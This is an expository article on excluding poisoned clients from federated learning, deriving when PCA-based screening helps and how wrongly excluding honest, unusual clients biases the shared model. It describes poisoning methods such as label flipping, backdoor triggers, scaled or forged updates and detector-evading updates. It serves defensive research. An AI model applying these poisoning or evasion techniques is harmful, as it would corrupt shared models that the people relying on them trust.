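# Excluding suspected poisoned clients before federated training: detection with principal component analysis and the cost of removing honest clients

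## Federated training, poisoned clients and the decision to exclude

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each participant, called a client, may be a phone, hospital, bank or sensor. It trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared model. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk models among the systems that work this way. Because the server never sees a client's data, it cannot check them, and a client with a broken camera, mislabelled records or hostile intent contributes to the shared model like any other.

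One remedy is to identify poisoned clients and exclude them before training begins. Detection often relies on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most. The drawback is that this can also exclude honest clients whose data are merely unusual.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term federated learning and its standard averaging rule, federated averaging (FedAvg). Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model, which is a long list of numbers (parameters) $w_t$. It picks a random set of clients and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ works through its own $n_k$ examples in small batches. After each batch $b$ it shifts the parameters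 a little in the direction that lowers the error, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. After one or more passes over its data the client returns its version, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages the versions by amount of data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The sum runs over the clients that took part, and $n$ is the total number of their examples. If we write client $k$'s update as the change it made, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the rule becomes $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\,\Delta_k$.

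When ten clients hold equal amounts of data, averaging reduces the effect of one client's moderate error to a tenth. But the formula doesn't limit the size of an update. A client can cancel this reduction by multiplying its update by ten, and the server then adds the full original update to the shared model.

Khan and colleagues distinguish cross-device training, in which a tiny fraction of thousands to billions of phones or other devices takes part in each round, from cross-silo training, in which up to about 100 organisations all take part in every round. Losing one hospital from a federation of twenty matters far more than losing one phone among millions. However, a phone may take part only once, which leaves little evidence for deciding whether to exclude it.

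### What makes a client poisoned

A client's inputs can be corrupted while its labels stay correct. Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, study noise and blur. With noise, a client holds $x + \sigma\varepsilon$ in place of a clean image $x$, where $\varepsilon$ is random and $\sigma$ sets the strength. With blur, each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. A picture of a dog is still labelled "dog", but it is grainy or smeared. They chose these corruptions because worn and miscalibrated sensors cause this kind of damage even without an attacker.

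Label-flipping attacks change the labels of training images but not the images themselves. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes flipping labels at random, flipping them all to one class that the attacker prefers, or inverting them, so that among ten digits a 0 becomes a 9 and a 1 becomes an 8. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also alters the images, adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some of them and relabelling those with a target class. The finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so its overall accuracy gives almost no hint of the attack. In the paper's example, a self-driving car reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a particular sticker.

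An attacker who controls the client's software can also write the update directly. Crude versions of this attack send random numbers or an honest update with its sign reversed. A subtler version, "A Little Is Enough", estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, then sets its own values just far enough from the mean to shift the average while still looking ordinary. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites research that rates direct manipulation as more dangerous than poisoned data, since poisoned data can do harm only by changing the parameters. A check on clients' data will miss an attacker who holds clean data and forges the update.

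*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists failures that involve no attacker: clients that never report back, bugs in the software that prepares a client's data, and noisy updates. Such bugs are much harder to find than in a data centre, where an engineer can open the files. The server may treat a fault and an attack alike, but a faulty client does not adapt to evade the detector, and its owner would probably want to know about the fault.

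Many poisoning attacks are known, but it is less clear how much harm they do in practice. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 papers on attacks, including privacy attacks, and found at least one questionable assumption or evaluation flaw in each. One recurring problem was the assumed share of malicious clients.

### When the server can act

The earliest a server can exclude a client is before the first training round. Waffle, a detector from Licciardi and colleagues, has each client compute a short numerical summary of its own data and send it once. The server passes the summary to a classifier that it has already trained on public images, some clean and some deliberately corrupted. Clients that the classifier labels malicious never join. Defences at this stage are uncommon, and the scheme in which Khan and colleagues sort defences by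 phase has no entry for them. It covers defences that act during the clients' own training, before and after averaging, and after training ends.

A server can instead let every client send one ordinary update, then screen the updates. This uses a round of communication, but the updates contain traces of wrong labels, which a summary of the images alone would miss.

Other defences monitor clients throughout training. *STAR-FL* (2026) compares the clients' updates separately in each round. FLDetector, which Khan and colleagues examine closely, uses several past rounds to predict each client's next update and treats clients as suspicious if their actual updates are far from the prediction. Once it identifies a client as malicious, the server stops training, removes the client and starts training again. The method needs a regular history of updates from every client, so it does not suit cross-device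 training.

Finally, the server can change the averaging rule instead of excluding clients. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this robust aggregation and lists it among the common defences. A simple example is the trimmed mean. If five clients propose the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0 for one parameter, the plain mean is 2.64, but dropping the highest and lowest values first gives 1.1. This also discards the 0.9 proposed by an honest client, but only for that parameter and in that round.

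*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) points to recent evidence that filtering clients and then averaging robustly works particularly well against poisoning. Other methods use an early check more gently. In *FL-PBM* (2026), clients run PCA on their own images before training and blur the suspicious ones, so the clients can stay. Licciardi's *WASA* (2026) uses an early suspicion score to decide how to sample clients, with a rule that can be set anywhere between strict exclusion and ordinary averaging.

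The case for strict exclusion at the start is that a poisoned client that never joins does no damage and uses no bandwidth. A robust average can outweigh a poisoned client's updates, but the client keeps sending them until training ends. Licciardi and colleagues add that robust averages tend to fail once attackers form a majority. A classifier trained in advance does not depend on the majority being honest.

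A server that excludes clients early must judge each one on a single summary or update, where a method that waited would have dozens. A client can also look clean at the start and turn bad later, because a sensor fails or an attacker waits. A wrongful exclusion tends to last, because the excluded client sends nothing more that could clear it. Licciardi and colleagues present Waffle as a first layer that other defences should back up, and they leave backdoors and manipulated updates to future work.

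### How principal component analysis works

In a simple example, six clients each report two numbers about their images, graininess and colour cast, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Clients A to E are honest and F has a damaged camera.

| Client | Reported values | After centring | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | −1.41 | 1.41 |
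| C | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| D | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| E | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 0 |
| F | (8, 8) | (5, 5) | 7.07 | 0 |

Centring comes first: subtract the average client, here (3, 3), from every row. Next comes the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how far the two vary together. With the centred rows stacked in a matrix $X$ and $m$ clients,

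$$S = \frac{1}{m-1} X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 6.8 & 6.0 \\ 6.0 & 6.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of $S$, the directions $v$ that $S$ scales without turning, so that $Sv = \lambda v$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the variance of the data along $v$. Here the first component is the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with eigenvalue 12.8, and the second, at right angles to it, is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ with eigenvalue 0.8. The first component therefore accounts for 12.8 of the total variance of 13.6, or 94 percent. A client's score on a component is the dot product of its centred row with that component. F's score on the first component is $(5 + 5)/\sqrt{2} = 7.07$.

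F stands apart on the first component and is average on the second. The first component exists because of F. Without F, the five honest clients vary equally in all directions, with a standard deviation of 1, so no direction has more variance than another for PCA to pick out. The separation between the two groups, meaning the distance between their averages divided by the spread within a group, is about 8.5 in this example, a large value that makes detection easier.

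PCA gives each client a score, but someone must choose the threshold for exclusion. A common rule flags scores more than two standard deviations from the mean. This rule would miss F, because F inflates the standard deviation to 3.58 and its own score is only 1.98 standard deviations from the mean. Distance from the median score of −1.41 separates F better, since F lies 8.49 away and every honest client lies within 1.41. The choice of threshold can therefore matter as much as the PCA. The first principal component also captures the largest source of variation, whether or not poisoning caused it.

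Real updates have far more than two entries. One of the small image models of McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 parameters, so each update is a point in that many dimensions. *STAR-FL* takes only the last layer of each update, reduces it to two scores by PCA, groups the clients into clusters and measures each client's distance from the centre of its cluster. Waffle instead applies PCA to each client's images to condense them into the summary that the client sends, and relies on the classifier to identify suspect clients.

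### Counting the mistakes

A detector can correctly flag a poisoned client or clear an honest one, and it can wrongly flag an honest client or miss a poisoned one. Suppose 20 of a federation's 100 clients are poisoned, a share that Khan and colleagues describe as a common benchmark, and the detector flags 24.

| | Flagged and excluded | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (20) | 16 caught | 4 missed clients |
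| Honest (80) | 8 false exclusions | 72 kept |

Precision, the share of flagged clients that are poisoned, is 67 percent (16 of 24). Recall, the share of poisoned clients that the detector flags, is 80 percent (16 of 20). The false-positive rate, the share of honest clients that it flags, is 10 percent (8 of 80). Overall accuracy is 88 percent, although a third of the excluded clients were honest. After screening, the training pool has 76 clients, 4 of them poisoned, so the poisoned share has dropped from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

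A stricter threshold would usually spare some of the eight honest clients but miss more than four poisoned ones. Licciardi and colleagues remark that high recall is often the better goal because it leaves fewer faulty clients in training. That is reasonable if honest clients are interchangeable, but much less so if one of the eight was the only hospital with data on a rare disease. Precision also falls as the base rate, the share of clients that are poisoned, shrinks, even if the detector stays the same.

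### Honest clients that differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same source. Clients' data are rarely IID, because people photograph different things and hospitals treat different patients. McMahan and colleagues treated such non-IID data, also known as heterogeneity, as a defining property of federated learning from the outset.

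Researchers simulate uneven data across clients by dividing a standard dataset unevenly. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. They drew each client's class shares $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall mix of classes (a tenth each) and $\alpha$ controls how closely the clients follow it. Every client's mix approaches $p$ as $\alpha$ grows without limit, and each client is left with a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

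For values of alpha in between, a class's share of a client's images has variance $p(1-p)/(\alpha+1)$, where $p$ is here one tenth. At alpha 100, a client has on average 50 images of each class, with a standard deviation of about 15. At alpha 1, the standard deviation is 106 images, and since no count can fall below zero, a typical client has one or two large classes and hardly any images of several others. Some papers apply alpha to each class separately. With ten classes, an alpha of 0.1 in those papers is equivalent to an alpha of 1 in Hsu and colleagues, so values from different papers are not always directly comparable.

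Heterogeneity among clients' data lowers FedAvg's accuracy even when no client is poisoned. Hsu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 30.1 percent in the most skewed settings, compared with 86 percent for a model trained on the pooled data. Changing the server's update rule to carry part of each round's step into the next raised accuracy to 76.9 percent, so the clients' data had been usable.

It also makes honest clients look poisoned. *FedPCA* (2025), whose name stands for performance-capacity analysis, not principal component analysis, compares honest clients that hold rare data with clients whose labels are wrong. Both groups show a higher loss than ordinary clients, so a cut-off on loss alone would exclude both. Telling them apart also required examining the model's internal features, where only the mislabelled clients' data formed distinct clusters.

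Around half of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used IID data. Defence is easier on such data because honest clients resemble one another closely, so a client that stands out is very likely poisoned. P V and colleagues find that most studies test a single non-IID setting, although the same defence can behave very differently when the data are split another way among clients.

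## Theory: what exclusion gains and what a false exclusion costs

Removing a client from federated averaging has two effects. It moves the average closer to or further from the one the honest clients would produce alone, and it leaves fewer clients whose random errors can cancel out. Licciardi and colleagues prove a short lemma about each effect to support their case for removing poisoned clients before training. The same algebra also measures the harm done by removing honest clients by mistake.

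### Removing every poisoned client and nobody else

Suppose that $B$ of $K$ clients are honest, $M$ are poisoned, and all hold equal amounts of data. To keep the algebra simple, treat each update as a single number. (With many parameters, squared distances and variances add up across them.) Honest updates are independent draws with mean $\theta_b$ and variance $s_b^2$, and poisoned updates are independent draws with mean $\theta_m$ and variance $s_m^2$. The server wants to learn $\theta_b$. If it averages everyone, the expected result is

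$$\frac{B\theta_b + M\theta_m}{K} = \theta_b + \frac{M}{K}(\theta_m - \theta_b)$$

By the first lemma, the average shifts by the poisoned share times the difference between the poisoned and honest means. If 40 of 100 clients are poisoned and the means differ by 0.5, the shift is 0.2. A federation ten times as large with the same poisoned share has the same shift.

The second lemma covers poisoned clients that are right on average but noisy, so $\theta_m = \theta_b$. Averaging everyone gives a variance of $(B s_b^2 + M s_m^2)/K^2$, and averaging only the honest clients gives $s_b^2/B$. Removal lowers the variance when the first quantity is the larger one. Multiplying both by $BK^2$ and substituting $K = B + M$ turns that condition into

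$$s_m^2 > \left(2 + \frac{M}{B}\right) s_b^2$$

With 60 honest and 40 poisoned clients, removing the poisoned ones helps only if their variance is more than 2.67 times the honest variance. If 90 of the 100 clients are poisoned, the threshold rises to 11 times, because the average of ten honest clients is so noisy that adding even erratic clients improves it. If the two variances are equal, removing the 40 poisoned clients raises the variance of the average from 0.010 to 0.017 (taking $s_b = 1$). Licciardi and colleagues accept this and consider detection unnecessary for clients whose updates are unbiased and no noisier than honest ones.

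Both lemmas assume that the detector removes every poisoned client and no honest one. They also assume that all honest clients share one mean, so only poisoning causes systematic differences between clients. The lemmas compare removal only with the plain average, although Licciardi and colleagues present the result as showing an advantage over robust aggregation.

### When the detector makes mistakes

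The calculation in this subsection extends the lemmas to imperfect detectors and does not come from the paper. Let $F$ be the number of false exclusions and $U$ the number of missed clients, so that the server averages $n = B - F + U$ clients. Write $D$ for the distance between the poisoned and honest means. If the detector's mistakes fall on clients at random, the expected squared distance between the server's average and the honest mean is

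$$\text{error} = \left(\frac{U}{n}\right)^2 D^2 + \frac{(B-F)\,s_b^2 + U s_m^2}{n^2}$$

The first term is the squared shift that the missed clients cause, and the second is the variance. The table gives the error for 60 honest and 40 poisoned clients when both variances are 1.

| Result of screening | Clients admitted | Error at D = 0.2 | Error at D = 0.5 | Error at D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.650 |
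| Perfect filter | 60 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| All 40 poisoned and 20 honest clients removed | 40 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 30 poisoned clients removed, 10 missed | 70 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.096 |

At $D = 0.5$, the unfiltered error of 0.050 consists of 0.040 from the shift and 0.010 from the variance. A perfect filter cuts this error by two thirds, and a filter that also removes a third of the honest clients still halves it. If the detector catches every poisoned client and removes $F$ of the 60 honest clients at random, the error is $1/(60 - F)$, which reaches the unfiltered 0.050 when $F$ is 40.

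The break-even point depends heavily on $D$. At $D = 2$, the server could lose 58 honest clients and still benefit from filtering. At $D = 0.2$, even a perfect filter doesn't help, because the poisoned clients shift the average so little that the noise they help cancel matters more. With equal unit variances, a perfect filter helps only when $D$ exceeds $\sqrt{K/(MB)}$, which is about 0.20 here.

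The relative damage from the two kinds of mistake also changes with $D$. Missing ten poisoned clients does less damage than excluding 20 honest ones at $D = 0.5$, but nearly four times as much at $D = 2$. Favoring high recall therefore makes sense when poisoned updates are far from honest ones, but is harder to defend when they are close.

The detector in the earlier example caught 16 of 20 poisoned clients and wrongly excluded 8 of 80 honest ones. At $D = 0.5$, it would reduce the error from 0.020 to 0.014, compared with 0.0125 for a perfect filter. This is about four fifths of the possible gain, even though a third of the clients it excluded were honest.

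Real detectors don't make mistakes at random. They tend to miss the poisoned clients that most resemble honest ones, so the formula probably overstates the harm from missed clients. They also tend to exclude honest clients that are unusual, and the formula can badly understate the harm of excluding those.

Some detectors guarantee a limit on false exclusions. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which machines exchange results with their neighbours without a central server. After a warm-up phase, each machine splits some of its data into two halves and sends its neighbours a gradient computed from each half. The neighbours use these gradients to calculate suspicion scores and cut their links to machines that score above a threshold. The procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of honest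 machines among those flagged (one minus the expected precision).

They prove that training on the remaining network approaches a solution without the lasting error that robust averaging leaves. Their bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{BT}$, where $T$ is the number of training steps. By that formula, losing a third of the honest machines would raise the bound by only 22 percent. But the proof requires all honest machines to draw their data from the same distribution, as Licciardi and colleagues' lemmas require a common mean. Honest machines are then interchangeable, so losing some of them does little harm.

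### When the excluded clients have something in common

Suppose instead that honest clients differ. A detector catches all 40 poisoned clients and wrongly excludes 12 honest ones, all from hospitals that treat a different kind of patient. Their mean update lies 2 away from the average of all 60 honest clients. The other 48 must then average 0.5 on the opposite side, since the whole group balances at zero:

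$$\frac{12 \times 2 + 48 \times (-0.5)}{60} = 0$$

After screening, the server's average is centred 0.5 away from the honest average. With a variance of 1 within each group, the error is $0.5^2 + 1/48 = 0.27$. Under the earlier assumption of a common mean, losing 12 honest clients at random would have given an error of 0.021. Admitting every client would have given an error of 0.050, so the filter increased the error even though it found every poisoned client and kept 80 percent of the honest ones.

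By the same calculation, if the mean of the falsely excluded clients lies 2 from the honest average, five false exclusions are enough to push the error just above the break-even level of 0.050, compared with 40 under random exclusion. Five honest clients among 45 flagged is a false discovery rate of 11 percent, which most evaluations would count as good. If all 12 are excluded, a mean only 0.68 from the honest average is enough to cancel the whole benefit of removing 40 poisoned clients.

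This conclusion depends on who the model is for, because error here means distance from the average of all honest clients, including those the server excluded. If the 12 hospitals will never use the model, the average of the other 48 would be a reasonable target, and the shift of 0.5 would no longer count as an error. Excluding clients before training is therefore also a decision about whom the model should serve, though the people running the server may not realize they are making it.

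*BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) describes the same problem for clients that hold different classes of data. Let $p_{iz}$ be the share of class $z$ in client $i$'s data and $\gamma_z$ the expected gradient on examples of that class. Client $i$'s expected gradient is then $\sum_z p_{iz}\gamma_z$. Excluding the clients that hold most of one class lowers the weight of that class's gradient in the average, and excluding every client that has examples of the class removes it. The remaining clients can't replace it, however many there are, because they have no examples of the class.

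Many robust averaging rules select a subset of the updates, and Bao and He show that these rules can produce such a shift even when no client is poisoned, a problem they call selection bias. In their illustration, honest gradients form two clusters of unequal size, and three standard rules all settle on the larger one. If each cluster represented one class, the trained model would assign every example to the class of the larger cluster. Bao and He therefore propose as a minimum requirement that, when no client is poisoned, a rule's output should approach the honest average as the sampling noise in each client's gradient disappears. Their method estimates each client's mix of classes from its gradient and drops clients whose estimate is impossible, for example because one class has a strongly negative share, while clients with unusual but possible mixes can stay. The server needs a few examples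 of its own to make these estimates.

### How screening errors affect a whole training run

The calculations so far cover a single average, but training involves many. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses how screening affects the full process. In each round, its detector compares changes in a language model's normalization layers, a small set of parameters that rescale signals inside the network, and excludes suspicious updates. The analysis depends only on which clients remain, so it also applies to other ways of choosing them.

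They define the screening error in round $t$ as the difference between the expected direction of the screened average and the gradient that all honest clients together would produce. Its length satisfies

$$\|e_t\| \le (1-\mu_t)\,\chi_t + 2G\mu_t + \varrho_t$$

The term $2G\mu_t$ accounts for poisoned clients that detection misses, where $\mu_t$ is their total weight in the average and $G$ is an upper limit on the length of both the poisoned updates and the honest gradient. In the first lemma, the shift was $M/K$ times the actual difference between the two. This term uses the worst case instead, since two vectors of length at most $G$ can differ by at most $2G$.

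False exclusions affect the bound through $\chi_t$, the distance between the average gradient of the remaining honest clients and that of all honest clients. In the hospital example, $\chi_t$ is 0.5. The number of excluded clients doesn't appear in the bound. If the remaining honest clients represent the honest population well, $\chi_t$ is small even after many exclusions.

The last term, $\varrho_t$, measures how far the clients' local training drifts from the gradient at the shared model. It is zero if each client takes a single step and can grow with the number of local steps. This drift occurs even without poisoning, and screening does little to reduce it.

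Li and colleagues then bound the average squared gradient of the honest clients' joint loss over $T$ rounds, a standard measure of how far training remains from a solution. For a constant step size $\eta$, the bound is

$$\frac{2(F_0 - F_{\inf})}{\eta T} + 2(1 + L\eta)\,\bar\beta^2 + L\eta\,\bar\nu^2$$

Here $F_0$ is the loss at the start, $F_{\inf}$ is a lower bound on the loss, and $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change. $\bar\beta^2$ is the average squared bound on the screening error, and $\bar\nu^2$ is the average variance of the updates. The first term shrinks as training continues and the last shrinks with smaller steps, but the middle term remains. A server can therefore reduce the extra noise from having fewer clients by training longer with smaller steps, but it can't remove a systematic shift that way.

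Even random exclusion can cause a shift that lasts through every round if it happens once, at the start, and honest clients differ. If the means of 60 honest clients vary with a standard deviation of 1, permanently removing 20 at random produces an expected squared shift of about $1/40 - 1/60 = 0.008$. That is small compared with the 0.25 in the hospital example.

The analysis assumes a smooth loss with a lower limit, a step size of at most $1/(4L)$, and at least one honest client in each average. The limit $G$ fails if an attacker can multiply its update without restriction, so the server would also have to cap the size of updates. Li and colleagues' detector needs further conditions: fewer than half of all clients are malicious, they keep the same identities, and they don't deliberately imitate honest normalization changes. The theorem gives the consequences of a screening error of a given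 size, but it does not guarantee that the error is small. Experiments are needed to determine whether a detector achieves a small error.

### How early a server can judge

The honest-majority requirement is harder to meet at the start of training, when the server has seen few clients. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the server samples 20 of 200 clients per round. If 80 of the 200 are poisoned, the chance that at least half of the first 20 are poisoned is about 23 percent. A detector that treats the middle of the group as normal could then exclude the honest clients and keep the poisoned ones.

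Li and colleagues therefore wait until the server has observed 100 different clients, which takes about seven rounds. They bound the probability that at least half of $N$ observed clients are malicious by $\exp(-2N(\tfrac12 - \alpha)^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the malicious share of all clients. For 100 observed clients and an $\alpha$ of 40 percent, the bound is 14 percent, although the exact probability is well below 1 percent. Waffle's pre-trained classifier avoids this problem.

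Waiting also allows more than one check per client. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), which studies backdoor detection in networks without a server, models each check with two error rates, the probability of rejecting an honest update and the probability of accepting a malicious one. It assumes results are independent from round to round and derives bounds on the probabilities of ejecting honest and malicious participants.

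Repeating the check could reduce both false exclusions and missed poisoned clients if the results are independent. Suppose one check rejects an honest client with probability 10 percent and a poisoned client with probability 80 percent. A server that excludes clients after a single rejection in the first round loses 10 percent of its honest clients. A server that runs ten checks and requires at least five rejections loses only 0.2 percent and catches more than 99 percent of the poisoned clients.

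It is plausible that mistakes are independent from round to round if they come from random noise in the updates. It is much less plausible for a hospital with unusual patients, because its data are just as unusual in the tenth round as in the first. Repeated checks would correct many of the random false exclusions, which do relatively little damage, but few of the systematic ones, which do the most.

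### When keeping everyone is close to the best possible

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study when any defence can improve on the plain average. They consider clients with wrong labels that otherwise follow the protocol. Let $\delta$ be the poisoned share of clients, $A$ the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, and $\xi$ the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and that average. With the plain average, the error remaining after long training is at most of order $\delta^2 A^2$. This matches the first lemma, where the squared shift was $(M/K)^2 D^2$.

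For robust averages, the corresponding bound is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$, where $\rho$ measures how closely a rule can approximate the honest average and is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1. These rules limit the influence of extreme poisoned updates, but their error grows with the differences among honest clients. When honest clients differ so much that $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, the bound for the trimmed mean is $1/(1-2\delta)^2$ times the bound for the plain average. This ratio is 1.6 when 10 percent of clients are poisoned and 25 when 40 percent are.

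Peng and colleagues also prove a lower limit of order $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$ for every method that works without knowledge of which clients are poisoned. This includes PCA screening, which uses only what the clients send. If poisoned clients lie no further from the honest average than some honest clients do, no such method can improve on the plain average by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

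Bao and He derive a similar limit with a simpler argument. Poisoned clients can copy the behaviour of honest clients that hold particular classes. A rule that keeps all honest clients must also keep these poisoned clients, which together shift the average mix of classes in proportion to their share of the federation.

Both limits describe worst cases, in which a poisoned client can look like an unusual honest one. They don't rule out better results when poisoning produces a pattern that no honest client's data would contain, as heavy image noise might.

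## Theory: when principal components can separate poisoned from honest clients

PCA ranks directions by variation alone, so it can expose poisoned clients only if poisoning adds more variation in some direction than honest differences and random noise do. The amount poisoning adds depends on how many clients are poisoned and how far they lie from the honest ones.

### How poisoning changes the covariance

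Suppose a share $e$ of the clients is poisoned and their mean update differs from the honest mean by a vector $d$. The overall mean then lies a fraction $e$ of the way from the honest mean to the poisoned one. Measured from there, honest clients centre on $-e\,d$ and poisoned clients on $(1-e)\,d$. Squaring these offsets and weighting them by group size gives $(1-e)e^2 + e(1-e)^2 = e(1-e)$, so the total covariance is

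$$\Sigma = (1-e)\,\Sigma_h + e\,\Sigma_p + e(1-e)\,dd^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_h$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances within the honest and poisoned groups, and $dd^\top$ adds variance only along $d$. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) derives this decomposition for a detector discussed below. In the earlier example with six clients, the damaged camera's displacement contributes 12 of the first eigenvalue's 12.8, and differences among the honest clients contribute the other 0.8.

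To see when the poison takes the first component, suppose both groups vary in the same way, with variance $s^2$ along $d$ and, independently, at most $\lambda$ in any direction at right angles to it. The first component points along $d$ if

$$e(1-e)\,|d|^2 + s^2 > \lambda$$

When honest clients vary widely in some direction, so that $\lambda$ is much larger than $s^2$, the poison's term must exceed roughly the largest honest variance. If the standard deviation between hospitals is 3 along one axis and 1 along all others, a poisoned group of 40 percent must be displaced by 5.8 for the first component to align with $d$, and a group of 10 percent by 9.4. A 10 percent group displaced by 6 would hardly overlap with the honest clients along $d$, but the first component would still show the difference between hospitals, and the poison would appear only on the second.

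### Separation and error when the direction is known

If the server knew the direction of $d$, it could reduce each client to one score along it. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the server sets its threshold halfway between the two means. The probability of flagging an honest client and the probability of missing a poisoned one are then both $\Phi(-|d|/2s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. *An $\ell_p$ theory of PCA and spectral clustering* (Abbe, Fan and Wang, 2020) gives the same formula in terms of half the distance between the means. The table applies the formula to 100 clients, 20 of them poisoned.

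| Separation | Error rate | False exclusions (of 80) | Missed clients (of 20) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 24.7 | 6.2 | 36% |
| 2 | 16% | 12.7 | 3.2 | 57% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 91% |

Detection is therefore poor when poisoned clients resemble honest ones and improves quickly as the separation between the two groups grows. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) proves more generally that the error falls exponentially with the squared separation.

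When the groups overlap, the server excludes the honest clients nearest to the poison, which biases the average of the rest. In the earlier federation of 60 honest and 40 poisoned clients, each sending a single number, a midpoint threshold at a separation of 0.5 excludes 40 percent of the honest clients. The average of the admitted clients then lies 0.59 from the honest mean, in the direction away from the poison. The squared error is about 0.36, compared with 0.05 if the server had admitted everyone. At a separation of 2, the same rule reduces the squared error from 0.65 to about 0.05.

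The position of the threshold also matters. *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) shows that when the displacement is much larger than the variation within groups, honest scores cluster near $-e|d|$ and poisoned scores near $(1-e)|d|$, so the sign of the score identifies the group. But with a 10 percent poisoned group at a separation of 4 standard deviations, the honest mean is only 0.4 standard deviations below zero. Splitting by sign would then exclude 34 percent of the honest clients, compared with 2.3 percent for the midpoint threshold.

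### Few clients and many parameters

In practice the server must estimate the direction from the clients' own updates. With 100 clients and thousands of parameters, some directions show a large variance purely by chance. Statisticians study this problem with the spiked covariance model, in which noise has the same variance $s^2$ in every direction and one direction carries extra variance. Two quantities decide the outcome for $K$ clients and $p$ parameters:

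$$\beta = \frac{e(1-e)\,|d|^2}{s^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p}{K}$$

The first is the strength of the poison's signal relative to the noise, and the second is the number of parameters per client. As *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) sets out, when $p$ and $K$ grow in proportion, the first component carries information about $d$ only if

$$\beta > \sqrt{\gamma}$$

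Below this threshold, the overlap between the component and the true direction tends to zero. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this change the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. It simulates strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, one on each side of the threshold, which is 0.71 for 1,000 points in 500 dimensions.

For 100 clients and 10,000 parameters, $\gamma$ is 100 and the strength must exceed 10. This requires a displacement of about $6.5s$ if 40 percent of clients are poisoned and about $10.5s$ if 10 percent are. A server given the direction of the displacement would misclassify fewer than one client per thousand in either case.

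PCA always returns a first component, so getting one does not show that the signal was strong enough to detect. The limits that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) derive for large noise matrices in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* imply that the first component of 100 entirely honest clients would have a measured variance of about $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2 = 121$ times $s^2$. The threshold is sharp only in the limit. In *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, Nadler (2009) shows that for a fixed number of clients and parameters, the probability of losing the direction rises gradually.

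A better algorithm would not remove the limit. Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces*, prove that for two groups with at least as many dimensions as points, every method mislabels at least a quarter of the points in the worst case if half the distance between the means is below some constant times $\gamma^{1/4}$. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (2026) gives a requirement with the same dependence on $\gamma$ for methods with unlimited computing time. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering*, give evidence that fast algorithms may need even more separation than is statistically necessary if the clients form many groups.

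The server can make poisoned clients easier to detect by examining fewer parameters, as *STAR-FL* does when it keeps only the last layer, but this works only if the poison's effect is concentrated in those parameters. If the server keeps a quarter of the parameters, the displacement required for detection falls by 29 percent, from $6.5s$ to $4.6s$ in the example with 40 percent of clients poisoned. Detection becomes easier if the whole displacement lies in the parameters the server keeps, but harder if the displacement is spread evenly over all parameters, because half of it is then lost.

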